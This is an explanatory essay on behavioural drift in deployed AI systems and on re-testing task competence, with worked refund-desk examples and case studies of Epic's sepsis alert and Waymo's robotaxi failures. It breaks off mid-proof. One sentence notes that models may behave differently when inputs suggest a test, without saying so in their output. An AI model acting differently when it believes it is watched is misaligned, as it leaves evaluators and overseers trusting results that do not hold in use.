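# Behavioural drift in deployed AI systems and the re-testing of task competence

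## What does a test of an AI system's competence establish?

Organisations usually test an AI system before they deploy it. A retailer that wants a language model to decide refund requests, for example, might run the model on several hundred past requests, compare its decisions with those of experienced staff, and start using it once the two agree often enough. The retailer might then rely on that result for years. In that time the supplier may update the model, customers may start asking for other things, and the retailer may rewrite its refund policy. *Behavioural drift* is a change over time in what a deployed system outputs or does, whatever the cause. Operators watch for it because it can mean that the old test result no longer applies. To judge whether the result still applies, they need to know what the test established.

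A *competence evaluation* is a test that estimates how often a given system does a given task acceptably under stated conditions. People tend to quote the result, say 94 per cent, without the conditions. But the result applies only to a particular combination of system configuration, distribution of cases, surrounding conditions and scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between competing products.

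### What a score depends on

The configuration includes the model, its settings, the standing instructions in its prompt, the tools it can call, any stored memory and the software that serves it. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself, a program called a scaffold gives it tools and feeds the results back. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompt wording made less difference on a simple quiz of 198 science questions, where scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance could explain. The company hosting the model also matters. In one of Epoch AI's trials, a setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the host, so three supposedly different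 levels performed alike. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warn in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities".

In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same data can show a statistically significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An operator must also consider that real requests may come from a different population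 or in a different mix. Suppose the refund assistant decides 98 per cent of routine requests acceptably and 60 per cent of disputed ones. If nine requests in ten are routine, its overall rate is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or 94.2 per cent. If disputed requests rise to four in ten, the overall rate falls to 82.8 per cent, even though the assistant's performance on each kind of request has not changed.

The surrounding conditions are everything the system works with, including computing power, time limits, the services its tools reach, and the people who use it or take over when it fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports the results of running one Claude model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, under six allocations of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest cap. Raising the allocation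 to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, and success rates stayed within the noise. Above that level, the agent could use approaches that tight limits rule out, such as installing large software packages, so the limit changed what the test measured.

The people who use a system can affect its results far more than memory does. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants, language models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group using sources of their own choice. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may get better information from their users. The 94.9 per cent score accurately measured how the models perform when given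 a complete written scenario, which members of the public do not supply.

A test result also depends on the rule for what counts as acceptable. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the benchmark's automated tests. METR scaled the agents' results to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 per cent of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The score therefore depended on whether "solves the problem" meant passing the tests or satisfying a maintainer. The result doesn't establish a ceiling on ability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from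 2025. Graders can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

Even with all four held fixed, the score is an estimate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. An operator who re-tests once and finds the score 3 points lower therefore has very little evidence that the system has become less competent.

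A test can also mislead in a way that no record of its conditions will fix. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a model may detect such cues without mentioning them in its output. These cues are unlikely to be present in ordinary use.

### The envelope and the label

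A system's *capability envelope* is the set of conditions under which one can rely on its tested performance on a task. The *nominal label* is the name under which people file the task, such as "refund requests" or "freeway driving". A task can easily keep its label after its conditions move outside the envelope, because nobody has to rename it when they change. When a retailer starts selling furniture, for example, its refund requests now involve collection fees and damage in transit, but the entry in its records still reads "refund requests: tested, 94 per cent".

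No test covers every condition the system will meet, so the envelope of conditions in which it is considered competent always extends somewhat beyond the tested cases. Someone has to defend the inference from tested to untested cases. It is usually safe to infer from last month's refund requests to next week's, but extending the results from clothing to furniture needs an argument or a new test. Defining the envelope is easier than writing it down so that staff notice when they leave it.

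### Three kinds of change

Two pieces of notation help distinguish the ways a test result can go out of date. Let $X$ be the input, here everything the assistant receives about a refund request, and $Y$ the correct answer. $P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of request arrives. $P(Y \mid X)$, read "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. It is a probability because the input may omit a relevant fact, so two requests with identical inputs can have different correct answers.

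A *system change* is a change in the model, its settings, prompt, tools, memory or serving software. For example, the supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name, and the same request now receives a different reply. The distribution of requests, $P(X)$, and the distribution of correct replies to a given request, $P(Y \mid X)$, have not changed.

An *input shift* is a change in $P(X)$ with $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. For example, after the holidays, unwanted gifts make up half of all requests instead of a tenth, but the right decision on each request is the same as it would have been in October.

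In a *rule shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if the retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, the correct answer to a request on day 45 changes from yes to no. *Environment shift* means input shift, rule shift or both.

Researchers draw these distinctions but have not settled on names for them. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point to a 2012 attempt to standardise the vocabulary and note that new terms have kept appearing since. Rule shift is usually called "concept drift" or "concept shift". Input shift is mostly called "covariate shift", although *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in $P(X)$ and "pure covariate drift" when $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed.

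A single event can involve both kinds of change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which a model that rates borrowers by income slowly fails as pay goes up across the economy. Higher incomes among applicants are a change in $P(X)$. But if prices have risen too, the same salary may now go with a higher risk of default, which is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. How a change is classified also depends on what counts as input. If the retailer pastes its current refund policy into every request, a new policy changes $X$, and the assistant at least has the chance to apply it.

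Changes in the surroundings fit the scheme least well. Suppose the retailer dismisses the employees who correct the assistant's worst decisions before customers see them. The assistant, the requests and the policy stay the same, but a score that included those corrections is no longer valid.

### Why drift is only a symptom

Write $\hat{Y}$ for what the system outputs, and $P(\hat{y} \mid x)$ for how often it gives output $\hat{y}$ to input $x$ (language models can answer the same input differently on different occasions). The overall mix of outputs, which is what an operator sees on a dashboard, is then

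$$P(\hat{y}) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

Competence is a different sum. If an acceptable output is simply one that matches the correct answer, and the system has no information about that answer beyond $x$, the share of acceptable outputs is

$$C = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(\hat{Y}=y \mid x)\,P(Y=y \mid x).$$

The formula for $C$ includes the correct answer and the formula for behaviour does not, so a rule shift alone can lower competence without changing the output mix. The assistant that nobody told about the 30-day limit keeps approving day-45 returns at the usual rate, and every one of those approvals is now an error. An input shift can change the output mix without lowering competence, as when the post-holiday wave of returned gifts raises the share of approvals although each approval is correct. Behavioural drift is therefore an unreliable sign of lost competence, since it can appear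 without any loss and be absent when the loss is severe. A system change may or may not lower competence, since a new model can word its replies differently while making the same decisions, or make better ones.

Practitioners have reached the same conclusion from experience. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning models, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report that some shifts in the data do no harm and that some failures produce no detectable shift. In their example, an online shop uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, triggering an automatic alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining.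 Or someone may have altered a data format upstream and corrupted the figures. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from outside the model, such as campaign dates, error logs and market news, to tell them apart.

Operators are mainly concerned about a *harmful shift*, one that pushes performance below the accepted level. To recognise it, they need an accepted level and a way to check which outputs are correct, and many have neither.

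### What practitioners report

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) as NIST AI 800-4. The report uses evidence gathered in 2025 from 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, including security, legal compliance and effects on society at large. The category that concerns competence is "functionality", which covers whether the system continues to work as intended.

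They list the lack of baselines and thresholds under that heading. One participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A baseline here is a test score together with the four things it is specific to. An operator who kept the 94 per cent but discarded the prompt, the cases and the grading instructions cannot repeat the measurement, and so cannot measure a deviation from it.

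Operators also often lack ground truth. For live cases, the correct answer often comes late or is expensive to obtain, and sometimes it never comes. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and the retailer would have to pay someone to decide a refund request a second time. A *checked result* is an output whose correctness someone has established. Each one is direct evidence about $C$, but most operators have few of them.

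Rao and colleagues also name detecting degradation and drift as a barrier, which follows largely from the shortage of checked results. Without checked results, an operator can still track $P(X)$ and $P(\hat{Y})$, but neither contains the correct answer. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The other barriers they list are the burden of tracking performance over long periods and the lack of tools for comparing models systematically. They observe that, on functionality, participants worried less about what to measure than about how to measure it.

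All this is evidence of what practitioners find difficult. The workshops produced notes and opinions, which do not show how often deployed systems lose competence or how large the losses are. NIST AI 800-4 documents problems but does not prescribe methods. It sets no threshold for an alarm and no interval between tests, and it lists what should trigger a re-evaluation as an open question. NIST recommends procedures in a separate draft from January 2026, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but these concern how to choose, run and report a benchmark test. An operator who follows them will have a better baseline but will still have to decide when that baseline is no longer valid.

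## How can a task keep its name while its conditions change?

The task "refund requests" can keep its name while the mix of requests or the refund policy changes. Suppose that 90 per cent of requests in the test were routine, and the assistant decided 98 per cent of those correctly. The other 10 per cent were complex, such as a part-used product bought with a voucher, and it decided 70 per cent of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 95.2 per cent. A year later, the retailer lets customers settle simple returns themselves, so complex requests make up 40 per cent of those that reach the assistant. If its accuracy on each type of request stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to 86.8 per cent.

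This input shift raises the number of wrong decisions from 48 to 132 in every 1,000. If $c$ is the share of complex requests, accuracy is $98 - 28c$ per cent, so for a retailer whose accepted level is 90 per cent, the shift becomes harmful once complex requests exceed about 29 per cent of the total. An operator can do this calculation without retesting only if it kept the two separate scores, not just the overall 95.2 per cent, and both scores still hold.

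A rule change can reduce accuracy by as much. Suppose the mix stays at 90 to 10, and 100 of every 1,000 requests arrive between 31 and 60 days after purchase. Under a 60-day policy, the assistant correctly approved all of them. If the retailer cuts the period to 30 days without telling the assistant, those approvals become errors, and correct decisions fall from 952 to 852 per 1,000.

| Situation | Complex requests | Correct decisions in use | Score on the original test |
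|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| More complex requests | 40% | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Return period cut to 30 days | 10% | 85.2% | 95.2% |

Repeating the original test would reveal neither problem, because the test keeps its old mix of cases and its old answers. The two losses are about the same size but need different fixes. The retailer can deal with the new mix by sending complex requests to staff or looking for an assistant that handles them better. Adding one sentence to the prompt may be enough to deal with the new policy, though the retailer would then need to check the assistant on requests from days 31 to 60.

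### Drift or a gap in the original test

In both versions of the example, the test was right when the retailer ran it, but a test can also be wrong from the start. Suppose that purchases paid for by gift card have made up 3 per cent of requests since before launch. The test contained none of them because the retailer's old software stored them in a separate file, and the assistant decides only 20 per cent of them correctly. Its true accuracy on the first day was therefore 0.97 × 95.2 + 0.03 × 20, or 92.9 per cent. Nothing has drifted, but the test had an *original gap*, meaning that it left out a condition that was already present or that the retailer could have foreseen.

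A gap is harder to find than drift, because most monitoring compares the present with the past. The assistant has mishandled gift cards at the same rate since it started, so a chart of its behaviour shows no change. The retailer will find the fault only if someone checks the gift card decisions or a customer complains.

The distinction also determines what the operator should do next. After drift, the operator can usually repeat the old procedure on current cases with current answers. If the test had a gap, repeating it would leave out gift cards again, and the assistant would pass again. The retailer has to change how it draws its test cases and find out what else the old method leaves out. Any other shop that relied on the same test has the same problem, even if nobody there has complained. Until a better test exists, the safe course is to take the untested cases away from the assistant.

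An engineer can often tell a later change from a gap in the original test by running the failed case through the configuration that passed that test. If the old configuration gets it right and the current one gets it wrong, the system has changed. If both get it wrong, the engineer can check whether such cases were already arriving at launch with the same correct answer. If they were, this suggests a gap in the test; otherwise, it suggests that the task's conditions have changed. Real failures seldom have a single cause, and three well-documented ones involve both a gap and a later change.

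### The sepsis alert of 2020

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients who get treatment late are more likely to die. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that computes each patient's sepsis risk from their records and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital used the model but switched it off in April 2020 because it was producing too many false alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

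The environment shifted in two ways, though the task was still "sepsis alert" and the model had not changed. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, which changed the mix of patients. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus, so the same readings meant something different.

The change was not limited to Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same model's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent around the arrival of the first COVID patients, although the number of people in hospital fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The study did not check how many alerts were right, so it establishes that the model's behaviour drifted, but a loss of competence can only be inferred.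 Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because very ill COVID patients can also have sepsis.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

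All of those stays ended before the pandemic began, so the alert was already weak at Michigan under normal conditions. The developer's figures, which came from other hospitals, had not revealed this. COVID then made the alert noisy enough that people acted. If the hospital had treated the problem as drift alone, it could reasonably have waited for the wave to pass and switched the alert back on, but the model would still have missed two patients in three. The model needed to be tested on the hospital's own patients. Epic revised it in 2022, and the health news site STAT reported that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

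This is not evidence against sepsis alerts in general. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a different system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than for the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. The study was not randomised, so prompt confirmation may partly be a sign of better care overall.

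### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Many robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Three days later, the company published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to the company they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it should proceed. Few cars ordinarily do this at once, but during the blackout so many did that the requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

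In an invented example, ten people answer the cars' requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team clears 20 requests a minute. Waits are short when 15 requests arrive a minute, but at 60 a minute the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes. No car has become worse at crossing a junction. An engineer who tested cars one at a time, with a colleague ready to answer, could record excellent results and learn nothing about this failure. Those results depended on a person being available to help, and the blackout removed that condition of the test just when demand was highest.

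Waymo's account suggests that conditions had changed. The company set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. It reports that they worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to its present scale. By this account, conditions changed partly because Waymo's own fleet grew, and more cars could send more requests in a single blackout. The task was still called "crossing a dark signal" even as these conditions changed.

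Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated driving, gives more support to the other view. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he calls the road conditions unusual but foreseeable, and points out that he and a co-author had already called for emergency plans covering overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Writing before Waymo's explanation appeared, he guessed that the cars might have lost their wireless link or rejected every suggestion from their human assistants, or that their requests might have exceeded what the assistants could handle. Waymo's later account matches the last guess. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, a problem that a system treating each car separately has no good way to resolve.

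The two readings are compatible. The fleet's growth changed the conditions, and nobody appears to have tested whether the support team could keep up with a city-wide outage at the new size. Pausing the service until the lights came back would have been enough if the trouble had been only a freak event. To close the testing gap, Waymo would have to send the support system hundreds of simulated requests at once and measure the waiting times. Its post includes no such measurements. It reports 7,000 crossings, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long.

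Waymo has announced that it is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means asking for human checks less often. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once thought prudent, so the cars need to be tested again on how well they cross dark junctions without it. California changed the conditions around the cars with rules in April 2026. The rules set new standards for remote operations staff, as Sierra Daily News reported, and let emergency officials order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

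### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in November 2025. By April 2026, its cars were driving into roadworks. The fullest record of what happened is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make the fleet more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. A robotaxi recall mostly means new software, since Waymo owns the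 cars.

The filing gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so that a car would drive through the cones to avoid another hazard. Waymo's first recall filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, only outlined the remedy, and the amended version of 2 July gives the details. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Remote staff can also do more to help a car that has entered a zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

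The problem recurred, and Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software the same day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

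On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV called the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Rides on surface streets continued, at more than half a million a week.

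Two recalls followed on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's interim measure is to keep the cars off freeways, and it was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The second concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

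Waymo's robotaxis may have entered closed lanes because conditions changed or because the tests had never covered those conditions. Waymo attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" and describes the recalls as standard steps in validating its technology as it expands into more complex driving environments. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that roadworks are a daily feature of American freeways, so a service that could not reliably detect them was not ready to operate there.

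The evidence mostly supports the harsher view. Freeways had cones and closure signs long before November 2025. Waymo changed where it drove, and results from city streets could not establish how its cars would behave at a freeway closure. The details of closures always vary, since crews move cones overnight and a map can be wrong by morning. This variation is a permanent condition of freeway driving, much as changing websites are for the software agents that use them, so a test of freeway driving has to include it. A shift in conditions may also have contributed. The first incidents in the filing came five months after launch, and by then there may have been more roadworks or more Waymos encountering them. Without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or tell whether it rose.

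A fault caused by a change to the system can be linked to a particular release. Waymo also recalled its cars in December 2025 because they started moving again while school buses still had their red lights flashing, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links that fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. An operator can then consider restoring the earlier release. The June filing on freeways, by contrast, identifies no earlier release that handled closures correctly, and the recall covered every car capable of driverless freeway driving, so Waymo had no known good version to restore.

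Waymo defends itself by citing its strong safety record. It reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. Those figures can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how its cars handle closed lanes, because they are averages, like the 95.2 per cent on the refund desk, and construction zones make up a small part of all the miles driven. Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, adds that Waymo's published safety data concentrate on surface streets. A crash count would also leave out the autumn entries into closed lanes, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, although each put a car where road crews might be working.

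If closures had been new, Waymo could reasonably have updated the software for them and repeated the old test. With a gap in testing, fixing the incidents already seen leaves similar ones untested. Waymo's first response, in April, was to improve the fleet's awareness of closures, which suits cars that have driven into planned roadworks by mistake. In May the cars drove between cones into active work. The June software addressed both recognition and priorities, but the autumn incidents still followed. Keeping the cars off freeways is a more appropriate interim measure for a gap, because it limits them to conditions in which the company has evidence of competence. After its cars had trouble with flooded roads earlier in 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that it had similarly tightened the weather limits on its service while it developed a remedy.

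In its terms for lifting the restriction, the DMV also treats the matter as a gap. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before freeway service can resume in California, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, the conditions in which a company says its cars can drive themselves. Potter notes that the department has given no timetable. A list of past incursions and the software fix for each would be weak evidence of this ability, and results from closures not used to design the fixes would be much stronger.

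## How can the tested conditions be written down so that leaving them is noticed?

An operator can keep a system within its tested conditions only if someone has written them down as quantities that a monitor can measure while the system runs. A label such as "refund requests" gives a monitor nothing to measure. Engineers and researchers have proposed at least four alternatives: list the permitted conditions, score how demanding the cases are, mark out a region where success is predictable, or set limits on measured stresses. Each needs a different monitor and misses different changes.

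### Listing the permitted conditions

The operational design domain of a self-driving car typically lists road types, speed limits, map areas, rain, fog, daylight and traffic features such as roadworks. A monitor compares each entry with a sensor reading, a map or a weather report, so it can identify which limit the car has crossed. A driverless car that leaves its domain must bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling over, while a less automated car alerts its driver to take over.

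Testers can also sample from the list. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews how to test military AI agents and uses the driving industry as a model. Engineers in that industry cannot try every possible journey, so they work out which abilities the listed conditions call for, test those abilities in sampled scenarios, and state how much of the list they have covered. Covering every entry is much easier than covering every combination of entries. Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from different conditions, but they may still miss a fault that occurs only when rain, darkness and moved cones are all present. A car can therefore be within every limit on the list and still be in a situation that nobody has tested.

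The list is also useful only if the system can detect the conditions on it. Waymo's software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, and a rule to stay out of them does not work when the car has not detected one. A feed of planned closures from the road authority would be a better basis for the rule, because it does not depend on the car's perception.

The retailer could write a similar list for its refund assistant: clothing only, one item per request, paid for by card, worth less than £200, under version 7 of the refund policy. Ordinary software can check all five conditions against the order record and send anything else to staff. It would catch furniture and gift cards on the first day, and a new refund policy too, provided someone updates the version number. But a bitter dispute over a single shirt meets all five conditions, because none of them describes how hard a request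 is to decide.

### Scoring how demanding the cases are

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", measures a task's difficulty directly by scoring it on 18 dimensions (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five are fields of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Scores run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". They describe what a fully competent solver would need, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, so they don't depend on the system under test.

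The researchers wrote a rubric for each dimension, with example tasks at every level, and had GPT-4o use the rubrics to score 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks. Its scores agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

They then placed each language model on the same scales. For each dimension, they took the questions on which no other dimension scored higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and fitted a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Its accuracy on those questions was 62 per cent. Repeating the hardest ones many times would have lowered that to below 40 per cent, but the ability would still have been 4.3. An operator can use the ability score to separate what the system can do from the mix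 of cases it receives.

Comparing the two profiles gives a rough forecast. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above the second ability. For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the question's 18 demand scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They checked how often the statistical model gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, which the Michigan researchers also used to judge the sepsis alert. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69.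 The demand scores had a clearer advantage in calibration. On unfamiliar benchmarks, forecasts based on them missed the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, against 12 for the fine-tuned model.

The 0.75 matters most to an operator whose task may be changing, and the corresponding figure for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was only 0.71. That is probably enough to notice that a month's requests have become riskier, but too weak to judge individual cases. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), but the models tested are now old. Even these models often succeeded at level 5, so the scales need harder questions before they can measure the limits of current systems.

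Suppose routine requests at the refund desk score 1 for logical reasoning and complex ones score 3. If complex requests rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, a weekly chart of the scores would show the change, even though they are all still recorded as refund requests. Nobody would need to check any decisions to see it. The retailer has to keep the scoring model fixed, because a new one might score the same requests differently.

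A demand profile can miss a weakness peculiar to one system. The assistant gets most gift card refunds wrong, but a competent person may find them no harder than other refunds, and then the demand scores for gift card refunds would look ordinary.

### Marking out a region where success is predictable

Another approach starts from the system's own pattern of failures. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One does worse as roads become more winding, so a passenger who knows the route can tell whether to trust it. Others fail in patterns that winding roads and fog do not readily explain. An operator can use a boundary only if the system's failures are predictable.

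To define such a region, let $i$ be the case, $s$ the system and $u$ the user, and let $V$ be 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A predictor $\hat p$ estimates the chance of an acceptable result in advance. The region $\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}$ has to meet two conditions:

$$\mathbb{V}(\hat p, \mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}) \ge \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V \mid i,s,u),\, v)\big] \le \sigma.$$

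The formula requires the average predicted success within the region to be at least $\omega$, and the average error of the predictions, measured by a scoring rule $S$, to be at most $\sigma$. The limit on error is needed because a predictor that overestimates success could otherwise make any region look safe. The minimum success rate excludes a system that always fails, which would otherwise qualify because it is perfectly predictable. The formula includes the user because the same system can succeed with one person and fail with another, as the study of medical assistants found.

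Suppose the retailer requires predicted success of at least 0.90 and an error of at most 0.05, where the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Its predictor gives routine requests a 0.98 chance of success and complex ones 0.70. At launch, predicted success is 0.952 and the error is 0.039, so the whole desk is inside the region. When complex requests reach 40 per cent, predicted success drops to 0.868, below the 0.90 minimum, so the desk is outside the region. The retailer can bring the desk back inside by sending complex requests to staff.

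The cut in the return period leaves predicted success at 0.952, because the predictor has no information about the new policy. If the approvals that have become errors are routine requests, they raise the predictor's error to about 0.13, but this can be detected only by checking results. A monitor for this kind of envelope therefore has to track predicted success on every case and the predictor's error on a checked sample.

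### Setting limits on measured stresses

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, describe a system's situation using four stresses: how far the inputs have drifted, how little training data the model had, how much of its data someone has corrupted, and how far its computing resources have degraded. Their "competence envelope" is the set of conditions in which the model's predictions are reliable and it still relies on roughly the same input features as a reference version did. This is stricter than a capability envelope, which concerns only performance.

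In the main experiment, simple models predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be widely forwarded. To measure reliability, the researchers had each model give a set of answers meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time, and they accepted a rate as low as 88 per cent. They also measured how far the models' reasons moved from those of a reference version, with a limit of 0.20. Between January and May, the success rate fell from 93 to 82 per cent, while the reasons barely changed. Cutting the training data from 4,000 messages to 300 raised the distance from 0.13 to 0.33 but barely changed the success rate. An operator who tracked only one of these measures would have missed one of the two changes.

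The researchers' case for watching the reasons rests on a *separation theorem*, which shows that two models can have identical test results and behave very differently in use. The proof builds such a pair:

1. Take a model that gives each input a score and decides by whether the score passes a threshold. Pick a feature $v$ that equals 0 in every test case. On the refund desk, $v$ could mark payment by gift card, which the original test left out.
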